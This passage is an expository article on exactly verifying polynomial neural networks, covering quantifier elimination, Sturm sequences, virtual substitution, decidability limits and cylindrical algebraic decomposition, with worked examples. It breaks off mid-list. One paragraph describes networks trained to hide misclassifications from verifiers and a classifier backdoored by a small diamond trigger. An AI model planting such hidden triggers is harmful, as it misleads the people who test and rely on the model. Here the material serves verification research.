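# Exact decision procedures for properties of polynomial neural networks

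## Polynomial networks and properties that must hold for every input

Neural network verification means proving that a network behaves as required on every input in some region. This is difficult partly because many networks contain activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose formula involves an exponential. Some networks, however, use only addition and multiplication, so their outputs are polynomials in their inputs. A claim about how such a network behaves on all inputs is therefore a statement about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. Mathematicians have known since the middle of the twentieth century how to decide any statement of that kind exactly, but the running time of their algorithms grows steeply with the number of inputs, which limits their use.

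### Networks built from addition and multiplication

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and then usually applies an activation function to each coordinate. Common activation functions include ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and smooth curves such as the sigmoid. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) instead use a power $t \mapsto t^r$, and mention applications in computer vision, physics and finance. The simplest nonlinear case is $r = 2$, where each hidden unit squares a weighted sum. More broadly, a *polynomial network* is any network whose outputs are polynomials in its inputs.

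The outputs are also polynomials in the weights, and much of the theory concerns this dependence. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) treats an architecture as a map from weights to polynomials and measures its expressive power by the dimension of the set of polynomials it can represent. Verification starts after training, when the weights are fixed and only the input varies.

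A network small enough to expand by hand comes from Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*. Call it the running network. It has two inputs $x_1, x_2$, two squaring units, and two outputs, which are the scores of two classes $c$ and $c'$. The squaring units compute

$$u_1 = (x_1 + 2x_2)^2, \qquad u_2 = (3x_1 + x_2 + 1)^2,$$

and the scores are

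$$f_c = 2u_1 + u_2 + 2, \qquad f_{c'} = u_1 + 2u_2 + 1.$$

The network predicts whichever class has the higher score. (Classifiers often end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It preserves their order, so it can't change the winner and can be left off.) Only the difference of the scores matters for the prediction, and subtracting before expanding saves work: $B = f_c - f_{c'} = u_1 - u_2 + 1$. The two squares expand to

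$$u_1 = x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + 4x_2^2, \qquad u_2 = 9x_1^2 + 6x_1x_2 + x_2^2 + 6x_1 + 2x_2 + 1,$$

the constants cancel, and

$$B(x_1,x_2) = -8x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2 + 3x_2^2 - 6x_1 - 2x_2.$$

Class $c$ wins where $B > 0$, and class $c'$ wins where $B < 0$. For instance, $B = 1.12$ at $(-0.4, 0)$, so $c$ wins there, and $B = -2$ at $(-1, 0)$, so $c'$ wins there. The points where $B = 0$ form the decision boundary, which here is a hyperbola through the origin.

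The second standard way to get a polynomial network is to use bilinear layers. Many current language models contain gated layers, which apply two different linear maps to the same input, pass one result through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two coordinate by coordinate. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study the version without the nonlinear function, $g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$, where $\odot$ is the coordinatewise product. Each coordinate of $g$ is a product of two weighted sums, so it is a quadratic polynomial. Setting $V = W$ gives the squaring layer. Because $ab = \tfrac14\left[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\right]$, two squaring units can also replace one bilinear unit, so the two kinds of layer are close to interchangeable for verification.

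The evidence so far suggests that restricting networks to polynomials reduces accuracy less than one might expect. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers in language models reach the same loss as the usual gated layers when both get equal training time, and a marginally worse loss when both get equal data. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues also make the attention mechanism polynomial, at degree 5 per attention layer, and describe the resulting transformers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks. However, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that in some settings bilinear layers lag behind the best gated layers in both performance and data efficiency. The more practical obstacle is that few deployed language models use bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods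 for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default, so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

### Degree and the number of coefficients

The degree of a monomial such as $x_1^2x_2$ is the sum of its exponents (here 3), and the degree of a polynomial is the largest degree among its monomials. Weighted sums do not raise the degree, while squaring doubles it, so $L$ squaring layers give degree $2^L$, and ten layers give degree 1,024. In general, as Usevich and colleagues note, the total degree is the product of the layers' activation degrees.

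The number of coefficients depends on the number of inputs as well. There are $\binom{j+n-1}{n-1}$ monomials of degree exactly $j$ in $n$ variables, a count that *Learning Activation Functions* (2019) derives, and adding these up for $j = 0, 1, \dots, d$ gives

$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

monomials of degree at most $d$. For two inputs and degree 2 that makes six: $1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2, x_2^2$. Five inputs and two squaring layers ($n = 5$, $d = 4$) make 126, which is still comfortable. Now take the MNIST images of handwritten digits, on which Pearce and colleagues train bilinear classifiers. An image has $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels. A single bilinear layer gives up to 308,505 coefficients per class. With a second layer the count rises to about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$, or roughly 128 gigabytes per class at eight bytes a coefficient. The network itself is tiny by comparison: with two layers of 100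 squaring units and ten classes it has about 90,000 weights and biases.

Giving every hidden unit its own variable avoids the expansion and keeps every equation at degree 2, however deep the network is. For the running network, we add the equations $u_1 = (x_1+2x_2)^2$ and $u_2 = (3x_1+x_2+1)^2$ and ask about the sign of $u_1 - u_2 + 1$. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) translate ReLU networks into logic in the same way, with new variables for the values inside the network. However, a problem in 784 variables gains another variable for each hidden unit, and the exact algorithms handle high degree much better than they handle many variables.

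### Properties and their counterexample sets

A *property* is a claim about a network's outputs that must hold for every input in a stated region. Suppose, for example, that an output $f$ must never exceed some limit $M$ as long as each input $x_i$ stays between $l_i$ and $h_i$. The region is a box, and the property reads

$$\forall x:\ (l_i \le x_i \le h_i \text{ for each } i) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le M.$$

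The symbols $\forall$ ("for all") and $\exists$ ("there exists") are *quantifiers*. Negation turns each into the other, so the property is false exactly when there exists an $x$ in the box with $f(x) > M$. The set of all such inputs is the *counterexample set*, and the property holds exactly when this set is empty.

Verification tools work on the problem in this second form, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The rules of the field's annual competition also use this form. Its specification files define the counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that no input satisfies the specification (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

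Here is the same translation for four common properties, with $R$ standing for the region.

| Property | Sentence | Counterexample set |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound on a box $R$ | $\forall x \in R:\ f(x) \le M$ | $x \in R$ with $f(x) > M$ |
| Class $c$ beats class $c'$ on $R$ | $\forall x \in R:\ f_c(x) > f_{c'}(x)$ | $x \in R$ with $f_c(x) \le f_{c'}(x)$ |
| Robustness around an input $\xi$, where $R$ is the ball $\sum_i (x_i-\xi_i)^2 < \varepsilon^2$ | $\forall x \in R:\ f_c(x) > f_j(x)$ for every $j \ne c$ | $x \in R$ with $f_c(x) \le f_j(x)$ for some $j \ne c$ |
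| Monotonicity in the input $x_i$ on a box $R$ | $\forall x \in R:\ \partial f/\partial x_i\,(x) \ge 0$ | $x \in R$ with $\partial f/\partial x_i\,(x) < 0$ |

Robustness means that no small change to the input $\xi$ changes the predicted class. With $k$ classes, the set of counterexamples is a union of $k-1$ pieces, one for each rival class, and an algorithm can check them one at a time. Alexandr and colleagues measure the size of a change by Euclidean distance, as in the table. Another common choice is to let each coordinate change by at most $\varepsilon$, so that the allowed inputs form a box.

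Monotonicity matters in lending, where a better credit history should not lower an applicant's chance of a loan. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) certifies monotonicity through the sign of a partial derivative. It requires the derivative to be strictly positive, which is slightly more than necessary, since $x^3$ increases everywhere although its slope at zero is zero. The derivative of a polynomial is also a polynomial, so this is again a question about the sign of a polynomial. In the running network, $\partial f_c/\partial x_1 = 22x_1 + 14x_2 + 6$ is positive wherever both inputs are nonnegative, so $f_c$ increases with $x_1$ there.

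Some properties compare two inputs. Bollig's version of fairness requires that any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, receive the same decision. The logical sentence for this property quantifies over both applicants, which adds a variable for every sensitive feature.

All these counterexample sets are semialgebraic. A *semialgebraic set* is a set of real points described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". Boxes and balls are semialgebraic. On the real line, the semialgebraic sets are exactly the finite unions of points and intervals, so the set of all integers is not semialgebraic. If the region is semialgebraic and the network is polynomial, the counterexample set is semialgebraic. The condition on the region excludes many cases that people care about. For example, nobody can write down polynomial inequalities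 for "all photographs of a dog", and an exact proof about a ball around one photograph does not cover photographs outside that ball.

For the running network, take the property that class $c$ wins whenever $x_1$ lies between $-7/10$ and $-1/10$, whatever $x_2$ is:

$$\forall x_1\, \forall x_2:\ -\tfrac{7}{10} \le x_1 \le -\tfrac{1}{10} \;\Rightarrow\; -8x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2 + 3x_2^2 - 6x_1 - 2x_2 > 0.$$

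We call this the test property. Its region is a vertical strip of the plane, infinitely long in both directions. Its counterexample set is the set of points in the strip where $B \le 0$, so a tie counts as a violation.

A quantifier binds each variable in the test property, so the property is a *sentence*, which is either true or false. The shorter formula $\forall x_2: B(x_1,x_2) > 0$ leaves $x_1$ *free*, so its truth depends on the value of $x_1$. It is false at $x_1 = 0$ because $B(0,0) = 0$.

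### Sound and complete answers

A *decision procedure* for a class of sentences is an algorithm that halts on every one and correctly reports whether it is true or false. Such a procedure exists for sentences about polynomials over the real numbers, although in the worst case it can take a great deal of computation. Most practical verifiers offer weaker guarantees, which are described in terms of soundness and completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete.

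Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. On the part of the test strip where $x_2 = 0$, $B = -8x_1^2 - 6x_1$. With $x_1$ between $-0.7$ and $-0.1$, the first term lies between $-3.92$ and $-0.08$ and the second between $0.6$ and $4.2$. Adding the lower ends gives $B \ge -3.32$. This bound is correct but does not settle the sign of $B$, whose true minimum on this segment is $0.28$. The bound is loose because the calculation lets $x_1$ be $-0.7$ in one term and $-0.1$ in the other. *FAME* (2026) describes the same failure for abstract interpretation, a family of methods that push such bounds through a whole network. The bounds can be too loose to prove a true property, and the outcome is then "don't know". Cutting the segment into shorter pieces tightens the bounds, and many verifiers use this technique.

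A search for counterexamples that reports "true" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound, as Szász and colleagues observe. It is complete because a true property has no counterexamples to find. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues run, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150, so one unsound verdict cancels fifteen correct ones. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it, because it can supply an input that anyone can run through the network, whereas no single input can show that there are no counterexamples.

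### Why sampled inputs cannot establish a property

Testing is a search of this sort. One input with $B \le 0$ refutes a property, but however many inputs give $B > 0$, there may still be a violation between them. If we widen the test strip slightly, so that $x_1$ can go down to $-3/4$, $B$ simplifies to $3x_2^2 - \tfrac12 x_2$ on the new edge. Its values at $x_2 = -1, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1$ are $3.5, 1, 0.5, 2.5$, but at $x_2 = 1/12$ it is $-1/48$. Even for this quadratic in two variables, the counterexamples to the wider property form a sliver with an area of about $0.0004$, and a thousand random points from the part of the wider strip with $-1 \le x_2 \le 1$ would all miss it about three times in four.

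People can deliberately hide violations in larger networks. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting the standard attacks that look for such inputs, and discarded every case that a stronger attack could find. They then ran established verifiers on these networks and found bugs in three of the verifiers, which had certified properties despite a known counterexample. None of the 26 networks is polynomial, but polynomial networks can hide unwanted behaviour just as well. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained classifiers for photographed house numbers to answer "9" whenever the image contains a small black diamond. Comparing a classifier's outputs on clean images before and after this training does not reveal the change.

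*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) estimates how often a random input violates a property, using a sampler built for extremely rare events, instead of deciding whether any input violates it. The estimate is useful when exact verification is infeasible, but even a violation probability of zero does not prove that the property holds for every input. For example, the property "$(x-1)^2 > 0$ for all $x$" is false because it fails at $x = 1$, yet a random real number drawn from a continuous distribution violates it with probability zero.

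Finitely many evaluations can prove a property for every input if something else is known about the function. Polo-Molina and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. If $f(x_0) > 0$, then $f$ stays positive within distance $f(x_0)/L$ of $x_0$, so the proof is complete once such balls cover the region. Their method also works for networks that aren't polynomial. But the balls shrink wherever $f$ comes close to zero, and halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by about $2^n$ in $n$ dimensions. The method also requires a bounded region, whereas the test strip is unbounded and $B$ gets steeper without limit along it.

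The weights give every coefficient of the polynomial exactly, which is much more information than a bound on its slope. The exact procedures also check signs at finitely many points, but they compute those points from the polynomials so that the signs at each point hold throughout a piece of the region.

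## Removing a variable exactly by quantifier elimination

In the running network, whether $\forall x_2: B(x_1,x_2) > 0$ is true depends only on $x_1$, so we can hope to state the same condition using $x_1$ alone. *Quantifier elimination* means rewriting a formula that contains "for all" or "there exists" as an equivalent formula without them. For example, if $a \ne 0$, the formula "there exists a real $x$ with $ax^2+bx+c=0$" is equivalent to $b^2-4ac \ge 0$. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem shows that such a rewriting exists for every formula that combines polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

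### The theorem in two forms

In its geometric form, the theorem states that projecting a semialgebraic set $S$ in $n+1$ dimensions onto the first $n$ coordinates gives a semialgebraic set. The projection consists of all $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for which some $x_{n+1}$ makes $(x_1,\dots,x_{n+1})$ a point of $S$. For example, the circle $x^2+y^2=1$ projects onto the interval $-1 \le x \le 1$, and the hyperbola $xy=1$ projects onto the set $x \neq 0$. Each curve is the solution set of a single polynomial equation, but no system of polynomial equations describes either projection, so the definition of a semialgebraic set has to allow inequalities.

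Basu (2014) states the logical form in *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry*. For any formula $\Phi(Y)$ with free variables $Y$ and any number of quantifiers, there is a quantifier-free formula $\Psi(Y)$ that is true for exactly the same values of $Y$.

The two forms are equivalent, because "there exists $x$" is a projection. "For all" can be rewritten using negation and "there exists", so an algorithm that removes one "there exists" can remove every quantifier, working from the innermost outwards. If the original formula was a sentence, this leaves no variables, only comparisons between numbers such as $-\tfrac34 < 0$, which a computer can check.

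### Why one variable can always go

Suppose a formula has the form "there exists $x$ such that $F$", where $F$ involves polynomials $P_1,\dots,P_s$ in $x$ and some other variables $y$. Once the values of $y$ are fixed, each $P_i$ is a polynomial in $x$ alone, and unless it is identically zero, it has at most as many roots as its degree. These roots divide the real line into finitely many points and open intervals, and each $P_i$ has constant sign on each interval. We can record the signs in a table with one column for each point and interval. The formula is true for this $y$ exactly when at least one column satisfies $F$.

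Once the number of polynomials and their degrees are fixed, only finitely many sign tables are possible. "There exists $x$ such that $F$" is therefore equivalent to saying that one of a finite list of tables occurs. The remaining step is to express the occurrence of each table as a condition on $y$. For example, a single quadratic with a positive leading coefficient has three possible tables, and the sign of the discriminant $b^2-4ac$ determines which one occurs. The quadratic has no real roots if the discriminant is negative, one if it is zero, and two if it is positive.

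Polynomials of degree five and higher have no general root formula of this kind. But the tables depend only on the number of roots and the signs of the other polynomials at those roots, and an algorithm can find both without solving any equations.

### Counting roots with a Sturm sequence

The *Sturm sequence* of a polynomial $p$ begins with $p_0=p$ and its derivative $p_1=p'$. Each later term $p_{i+1}$ is minus the remainder from dividing $p_{i-1}$ by $p_i$, and the sequence stops at the last nonzero term. Let $V(a)$ be the number of sign changes along the sequence at $x=a$, ignoring zeros. By Sturm's theorem, if $a<b$ and neither is a root of $p$, then $p$ has exactly $V(a)-V(b)$ distinct real roots between them.

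Consider a network with one input and two squaring layers whose output is $f(x)=\tfrac14(x^2-3)^2+x$. The output increases where its slope, the cubic $p(x)=x^3-3x+1$, is positive. The Sturm sequence of $p$ starts with $p$ and $p'=3x^2-3$, and each later term is the negated remainder from dividing the two terms before it. Dividing $p$ by $p'$ leaves $-2x+1$, so the third term is $2x-1$. Dividing $3x^2-3$ by $2x-1$ leaves $-\tfrac94$, so the last term is $\tfrac94$.

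| $x$ | $x^3-3x+1$ | $3x^2-3$ | $2x-1$ | $\tfrac94$ | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | − | + | − | + | 3 |
| 0 | + | − | − | + | 2 |
| 1 | − | 0 | + | + | 1 |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| $+\infty$ | + | + | + | + | 0 |

The cubic has three real roots: one negative, one between 0 and 1, and one between 1 and 2. Since all three are below 2 and $p(2)=3$ is positive, the slope is positive for every $x \ge 2$. The output therefore increases over that range, and the proof uses only arithmetic on fractions.

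The method works because the number of sign changes drops at each root of $p$ and stays the same everywhere else. At a root, whether $p$ crosses zero or only touches it, $p$ and $p'$ have opposite signs just to the left and equal signs just to the right, so one sign change disappears. If a later term $p_i$ is zero at a point where $p$ is not, the division rule gives $p_{i-1}=-p_{i+1}$ there. These two neighbours have opposite signs, so the three terms contain one sign change whichever sign $p_i$ takes nearby.

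Every step is a division, so it also works when the coefficients are letters. For $x^3+ax+b$ with $a \neq 0$, the last two terms of the sequence are

$$-\tfrac{2a}{3}x-b \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{4a^3+27b^2}{4a^2}.$$

The signs at $\pm\infty$ depend only on the leading coefficients, and checking the possible cases shows that the cubic has three distinct real roots exactly when $4a^3+27b^2<0$. If the linear term of the network's output has weight $q$ instead of 1, the slope is $x^3-3x+q$, and the condition becomes $-2<q<2$. The calculation divides by $a$, so $a=0$ needs a separate branch with a shorter sequence. A general algorithm has to branch like this whenever a leading coefficient might be zero.

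A formula usually involves the signs of several polynomials, so the sequence needs a small change. If it starts with $p$ and $p'r$ instead of $p$ and $p'$, then $V(-\infty)-V(+\infty)$ equals the number of roots of $p$ where $r>0$ minus the number where $r<0$. For the cubic above and $r=x$, the result is 1, which matches its two positive roots and one negative root. Using $r^2$ in place of $r$ gives the sum of the two numbers, so both can be calculated. The sign table also needs a sample point in each open interval. Let $P$ be the product of all the polynomials that aren't identically zero. Between two neighbouring roots of $P$ there is a root of $P'$, so the roots of $P$ and $P'$, together with the signs at $\pm\infty$, cover every column. In *Tarski's Principle and the Elimination of Quantifiers*, Swan proves the theorem constructively using only ordinary algebra.

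### Deciding the test property

For the running network, we first collect the powers of $x_2$:

$$B = 3x_2^2 - 2(x_1+1)x_2 - (8x_1^2+6x_1).$$

The discriminant in $x_2$ is

$$4(x_1+1)^2 + 12(8x_1^2+6x_1) = 4(25x_1^2+20x_1+1).$$

The coefficient of $x_2^2$ is 3, so $B$ is positive for large $x_2$. It is therefore positive for all $x_2$ exactly when it has no real root:

$$\forall x_2:\ B(x_1,x_2)>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 25x_1^2+20x_1+1<0.$$

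The test property requires this for every $x_1$ between $-\tfrac{7}{10}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{10}$. The polynomial on the right is an upward parabola, so its maximum on an interval is at one of the ends. At $-\tfrac{7}{10}$ it equals $12.25-14+1=-0.75$, and at $-\tfrac{1}{10}$ it equals $0.25-2+1=-0.75$. Both are negative, so class $c$ wins on the entire infinite strip. The wider strip has counterexamples because the polynomial is positive at $-\tfrac34$, where it equals $\tfrac1{16}$. The parabola crosses zero at $(-2\pm\sqrt3)/5$, or about $-0.746$ and $-0.054$, so each edge of the original strip is about 0.046 from where the property begins to fail.

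### Virtual substitution

For variables that occur with degree at most two, there is a more direct method, *virtual substitution*. The values of $x$ that satisfy a quantifier-free formula $F$ form finitely many intervals, some of which may be single points. Each interval either stretches to $-\infty$ or has a left end, and at a left end some polynomial in $F$ is zero. To decide whether any $x$ satisfies $F$, it is therefore enough to test

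- a value to the left of all the roots, written $-\infty$;
- each root;
- a value immediately to the right of each root, in case the interval excludes its own left end.

The quadratic formula gives the roots, but a semialgebraic description cannot contain square roots directly. The method therefore substitutes the formula for the root and then rewrites each comparison using polynomials only. For instance, when $D \ge 0$, the inequality $A+C\sqrt D \le 0$ is equivalent to

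$$(A \le 0 \text{ and } A^2 \ge C^2D)\ \text{ or }\ (C \le 0 \text{ and } A^2 \le C^2D).$$

In the test property, a counterexample is a point of the strip with $B \le 0$. Substituting $x_2=-\infty$ gives no counterexample, because $B$ is positive there. Substituting a root gives $B=0$, which is a counterexample, but a root exists only if $25x_1^2+20x_1+1\ge0$. The remaining question is whether any $x_1$ in the strip satisfies that inequality, and the candidates are $-\infty$, the two edges and the two numbers $(-2\pm\sqrt3)/5$. The first lies outside the strip, and the edges fail because the value there is $-\tfrac34$. Either of the last two would lie in the strip only if $2\sqrt3\le3$, which after squaring becomes $12\le9$. Every candidate fails, so there is no counterexample. (Both inequalities are non-strict, so there is no need to test points immediately to the right of a root.)

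The restriction to degree two is serious. Even if every polynomial starts out quadratic, substituting a root of one into another can produce polynomials of degree 4 in the remaining variables, and the quadratic formula doesn't apply to these. Giving each hidden unit its own variable does not avoid the problem, because eliminating that variable substitutes its definition back in and brings back the high degree.

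### What a free variable adds

Engineers often want more than a yes or no answer. Quantifier elimination leaves free variables in place, so its output is the exact condition on them under which a property holds. *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (England, 2024) gives a small example in which the formula "$x^2+bx+1>0$ for all $x$" becomes $-2<b<2$. For a network, the free variable can be a threshold, an edge of the region or a weight.

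To find the margin by which class $c$ wins in the strip, we replace $B>0$ with $B>t$ and leave $t$ free. Eliminating $x_2$ gives $25x_1^2+20x_1+1+3t<0$, and eliminating $x_1$ over the strip gives $t<\tfrac14$. The score of $c$ therefore exceeds that of $c'$ by at least $\tfrac14$ throughout the strip, and this is the largest such margin. If the edges of the strip are free instead, with $l \le x_1 \le h$ and $l \le h$, the property holds exactly when $25l^2+20l+1$ and $25h^2+20h+1$ are both negative.

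A free weight requires slightly more algebra. In the running network, the second squaring unit contributes to the score of $c'$ with weight 2. Call this weight $w$, so that $B=u_1-(w-1)u_2+1$. Eliminating $x_2$ gives

$$(w-1)\left((5x_1+2)^2+1\right)<4,$$

together with one exceptional case, $w=5$ and $x_1=-\tfrac25$, in which $x_2$ cancels out of $B$ completely. On the strip, $(5x_1+2)^2$ is at most $\tfrac94$, so the test property holds exactly when $w<\tfrac{29}{13}$, or about 2.23. Someone who wants to fine-tune that weight can raise it by up to 0.23 without verifying the network again. Checking one value of $w$ after another would never establish that boundary exactly.

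### Alternating quantifiers

All the properties in the previous section's table need only "for all". Some questions about networks mix the two quantifiers. Suppose that $x_1$ is a measurement and $x_2$ is a dial that an operator can set anywhere from $-1$ to $1$ after reading the measurement. Can the operator always make class $c$ win, as long as the measurement lies between $-\tfrac{11}{10}$ and $\tfrac12$? As a sentence,

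$$\forall x_1 \in \left[-\tfrac{11}{10},\tfrac12\right]\ \exists x_2 \in [-1,1]:\ B(x_1,x_2)>0.$$

The inner quantifier goes first. For fixed $x_1$, $B$ is an upward parabola in $x_2$, so it is largest at an end of the dial. The inner part therefore becomes $B(x_1,1)>0$ or $B(x_1,-1)>0$, which is

$$8x_1^2+8x_1-1<0 \quad\text{or}\quad 8x_1^2+4x_1-5<0.$$

The first inequality holds for $x_1$ between about $-1.112$ and $0.112$, and the second between about $-1.079$ and $0.579$. These two ranges together cover the required interval, so the answer is yes.

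Swapping the quantifiers changes the question to whether one fixed setting works for every measurement. No setting does, because only settings below about $-0.88$ make $c$ win when $x_1=\tfrac12$, and only settings above about $0.98$ do when $x_1=-\tfrac{11}{10}$. Since the order of the quantifiers affects the meaning, an algorithm may reorder variables only within a block that shares the same quantifier, as England notes.

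Bollig gives surjectivity as another example with quantifier alternation. A network is *surjective* if for every output vector there is an input that produces it. For the running network, eliminating $x_1$ and $x_2$ from $f_c=y_1$ and $f_{c'}=y_2$ leaves $2y_1-y_2\ge3$ and $2y_2\ge y_1$. These two inequalities describe exactly which pairs of scores the network can produce. It is not surjective, since $(0,0)$ violates the first inequality.

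### Activations outside the theorem

The theorem covers more than polynomial networks. ReLU is semialgebraic, because $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ means that either $z>0$ and $y=z$, or $z\le0$ and $y=0$. Division and square roots are also semialgebraic. For example, $y=\sqrt z$ means that $y\ge0$ and $y^2=z$.

The exponential function is not semialgebraic, because a semialgebraic function of one variable eventually grows no faster than some power of $x$, and $e^x$ outgrows every power. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. It also doesn't cover standard transformers, because their attention layers apply a softmax in the middle of the network, where it can't be left off.

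Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all sentences about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and $e^x$, and the problem has been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an algorithm would yield one that verifies every network built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation, and vice versa. Verification only involves checking whether a counterexample exists, while Tarski's problem allows any mixture of quantifiers, but the two are equivalent because every formula with $e^x$ can be rewritten using only "there exists". This property, called *model completeness*, is weaker than quantifier elimination, which would remove the "there exists" as well.

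Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture from number theory limits which algebraic relations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, reach the same conclusion by a different route. They prove that, under the conjecture, every sentence can be proved or disproved from a short list of axioms. These axioms say that $e^x$ is an exponential function equal to its own derivative, on an ordered field where every definable bounded nonempty set has a least upper bound. An algorithm can then list all the consequences of the axioms until either the sentence or its negation appears. The axioms are true of the real numbers, so any answer it returns is correct whether or not Schanuel's conjecture holds. The conjecture is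 needed only to guarantee that the search stops, and nothing bounds how long it takes. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) still treats the full statement as a conjecture and cites a proof only of a weak version.

Weaker results hold unconditionally. *Verisig* (2018) proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights. It also argues that relaxing all the constraints by a small rational $\delta$ makes the problem decidable for deeper networks. For bounded inputs and a fixed error tolerance, Isac and colleagues report that computing the range of a sigmoid network's output is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ReLU networks. Many engineering applications can accept a small tolerance, so the open problem matters most when someone needs an exact answer, including when an output touches its limit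 without crossing it.

With sine, exact verification is impossible in general. Let $P$ be a polynomial with integer coefficients, and consider a network with squaring and sine units that computes

$$f(x,y) = P(x)^2 + \sin^2(y) + \sum_i \sin^2(x_i y)$$

for any real $x$ and for $y$ between 3 and 4. The output is zero only if $y=\pi$, every $x_i$ is an integer and $P(x)=0$. The property "$f>0$ on the whole region" is therefore true exactly when $P(x)=0$ has no integer solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every $P$. The argument needs an unbounded region, since a bounded one contains only finitely many integer points. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) finds the same divide in training, where the question is whether suitable weights exist. With sigmoid activations, decidability is equivalent to that of the "there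 exists" formulas with $e^x$, and with sine activations the problem is undecidable.

### Tarski, Seidenberg and the missing time bound

Alfred Tarski began work on the method in 1930. According to its publisher's account, *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* was due to appear in Paris in 1939, but the war stopped publication and only the page proofs survived. The RAND Corporation revived the project in 1948, partly out of interest in building a machine that could make such decisions, and J. C. C. McKinsey prepared the new text. Seidenberg's *A new decision method for elementary algebra* (1954) gave a second method, and the result is now called the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem. RAND also published *The Decision Method for Real Algebra: Is It Practical?*, a modified version of Tarski's procedure.

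Tarski's procedure removes one variable at a time, using a version of Sturm's method in which the coefficients are polynomials in the remaining variables. Each division raises the degrees of these coefficients, and each coefficient that might vanish adds a branch. If the formula contains $s$ polynomials, a straightforward version also computes a separate Sturm sequence for each of exponentially many products of them. The next elimination must process everything the previous one produced, so its running time can be exponential in a number that is already exponential.

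Tarski did not analyse his procedure's running time. Basu explains that no tower of exponents of fixed height bounds it on all inputs. Even short towers are enormous. Four 2s stacked as $2^{2^{2^2}}$ make 65,536, and a fifth gives a number with 19,729 digits. Leonard Monk later found a procedure whose running time stays below a tower of fixed height, and in the 1970s George Collins reduced the height to two with cylindrical algebraic decomposition.

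## Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Tarski's procedure rewrites a formula one quantifier at a time, whereas George Collins's cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), published in 1975, starts from the formula's polynomials. CAD divides space into finitely many pieces on which no polynomial changes sign, tests the formula at one point in each piece, and applies the quantifiers to the resulting truth values. Nalbach and Ábrahám (2025) state in *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* that CAD is still the only complete method in practical use for problems of this kind.

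### Cells stacked in cylinders

A *cell* is a nonempty connected set of points. It is *sign-invariant* for a polynomial if the polynomial has the same sign (positive, negative, or zero) at every point in the cell. A *decomposition* is a finite collection of cells that fill the space without overlapping.

A decomposition is *cylindrical* with respect to a variable order $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if, for every $k<n$, the projections of any two cells onto the first $k$ coordinates are either identical or disjoint. The cells of the plane therefore stand in columns above the cells of the line, the cells of three-dimensional space above the cells of the plane, and so on. The cells in one column form a *stack*. A stack consists of *sections*, on which some polynomial is zero, and *sectors*, the open regions between, above and below the sections.

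*Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (Lee, del Río and Rahkooy, 2025) illustrates this with the circle $x^2+y^2=1$. The points $x=-1$ and $x=1$ divide the horizontal axis into five cells. A vertical line to the left of $-1$ misses the circle, so the stack is a single cell. At $x=-1$ the line touches the circle once, so the stack has three cells: the point itself and the parts of the line below and above it. Between $-1$ and $1$ the line crosses the circle twice, so the stack has five cells. The right side mirrors the left, so the total is $1+3+5+3+1=13$. Each cell has a *sample point*, where the algorithm tests signs for the whole cell.

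### Projection: where the picture changes

Most of the difficulty lies in finding where to cut the lower-dimensional space. Suppose there are two variables. For a fixed value of $x_1$, each polynomial has finitely many roots in $x_2$, and these roots move continuously as $x_1$ changes. Their number and order can change only if

- two roots of one polynomial collide, and then its *discriminant* is zero;
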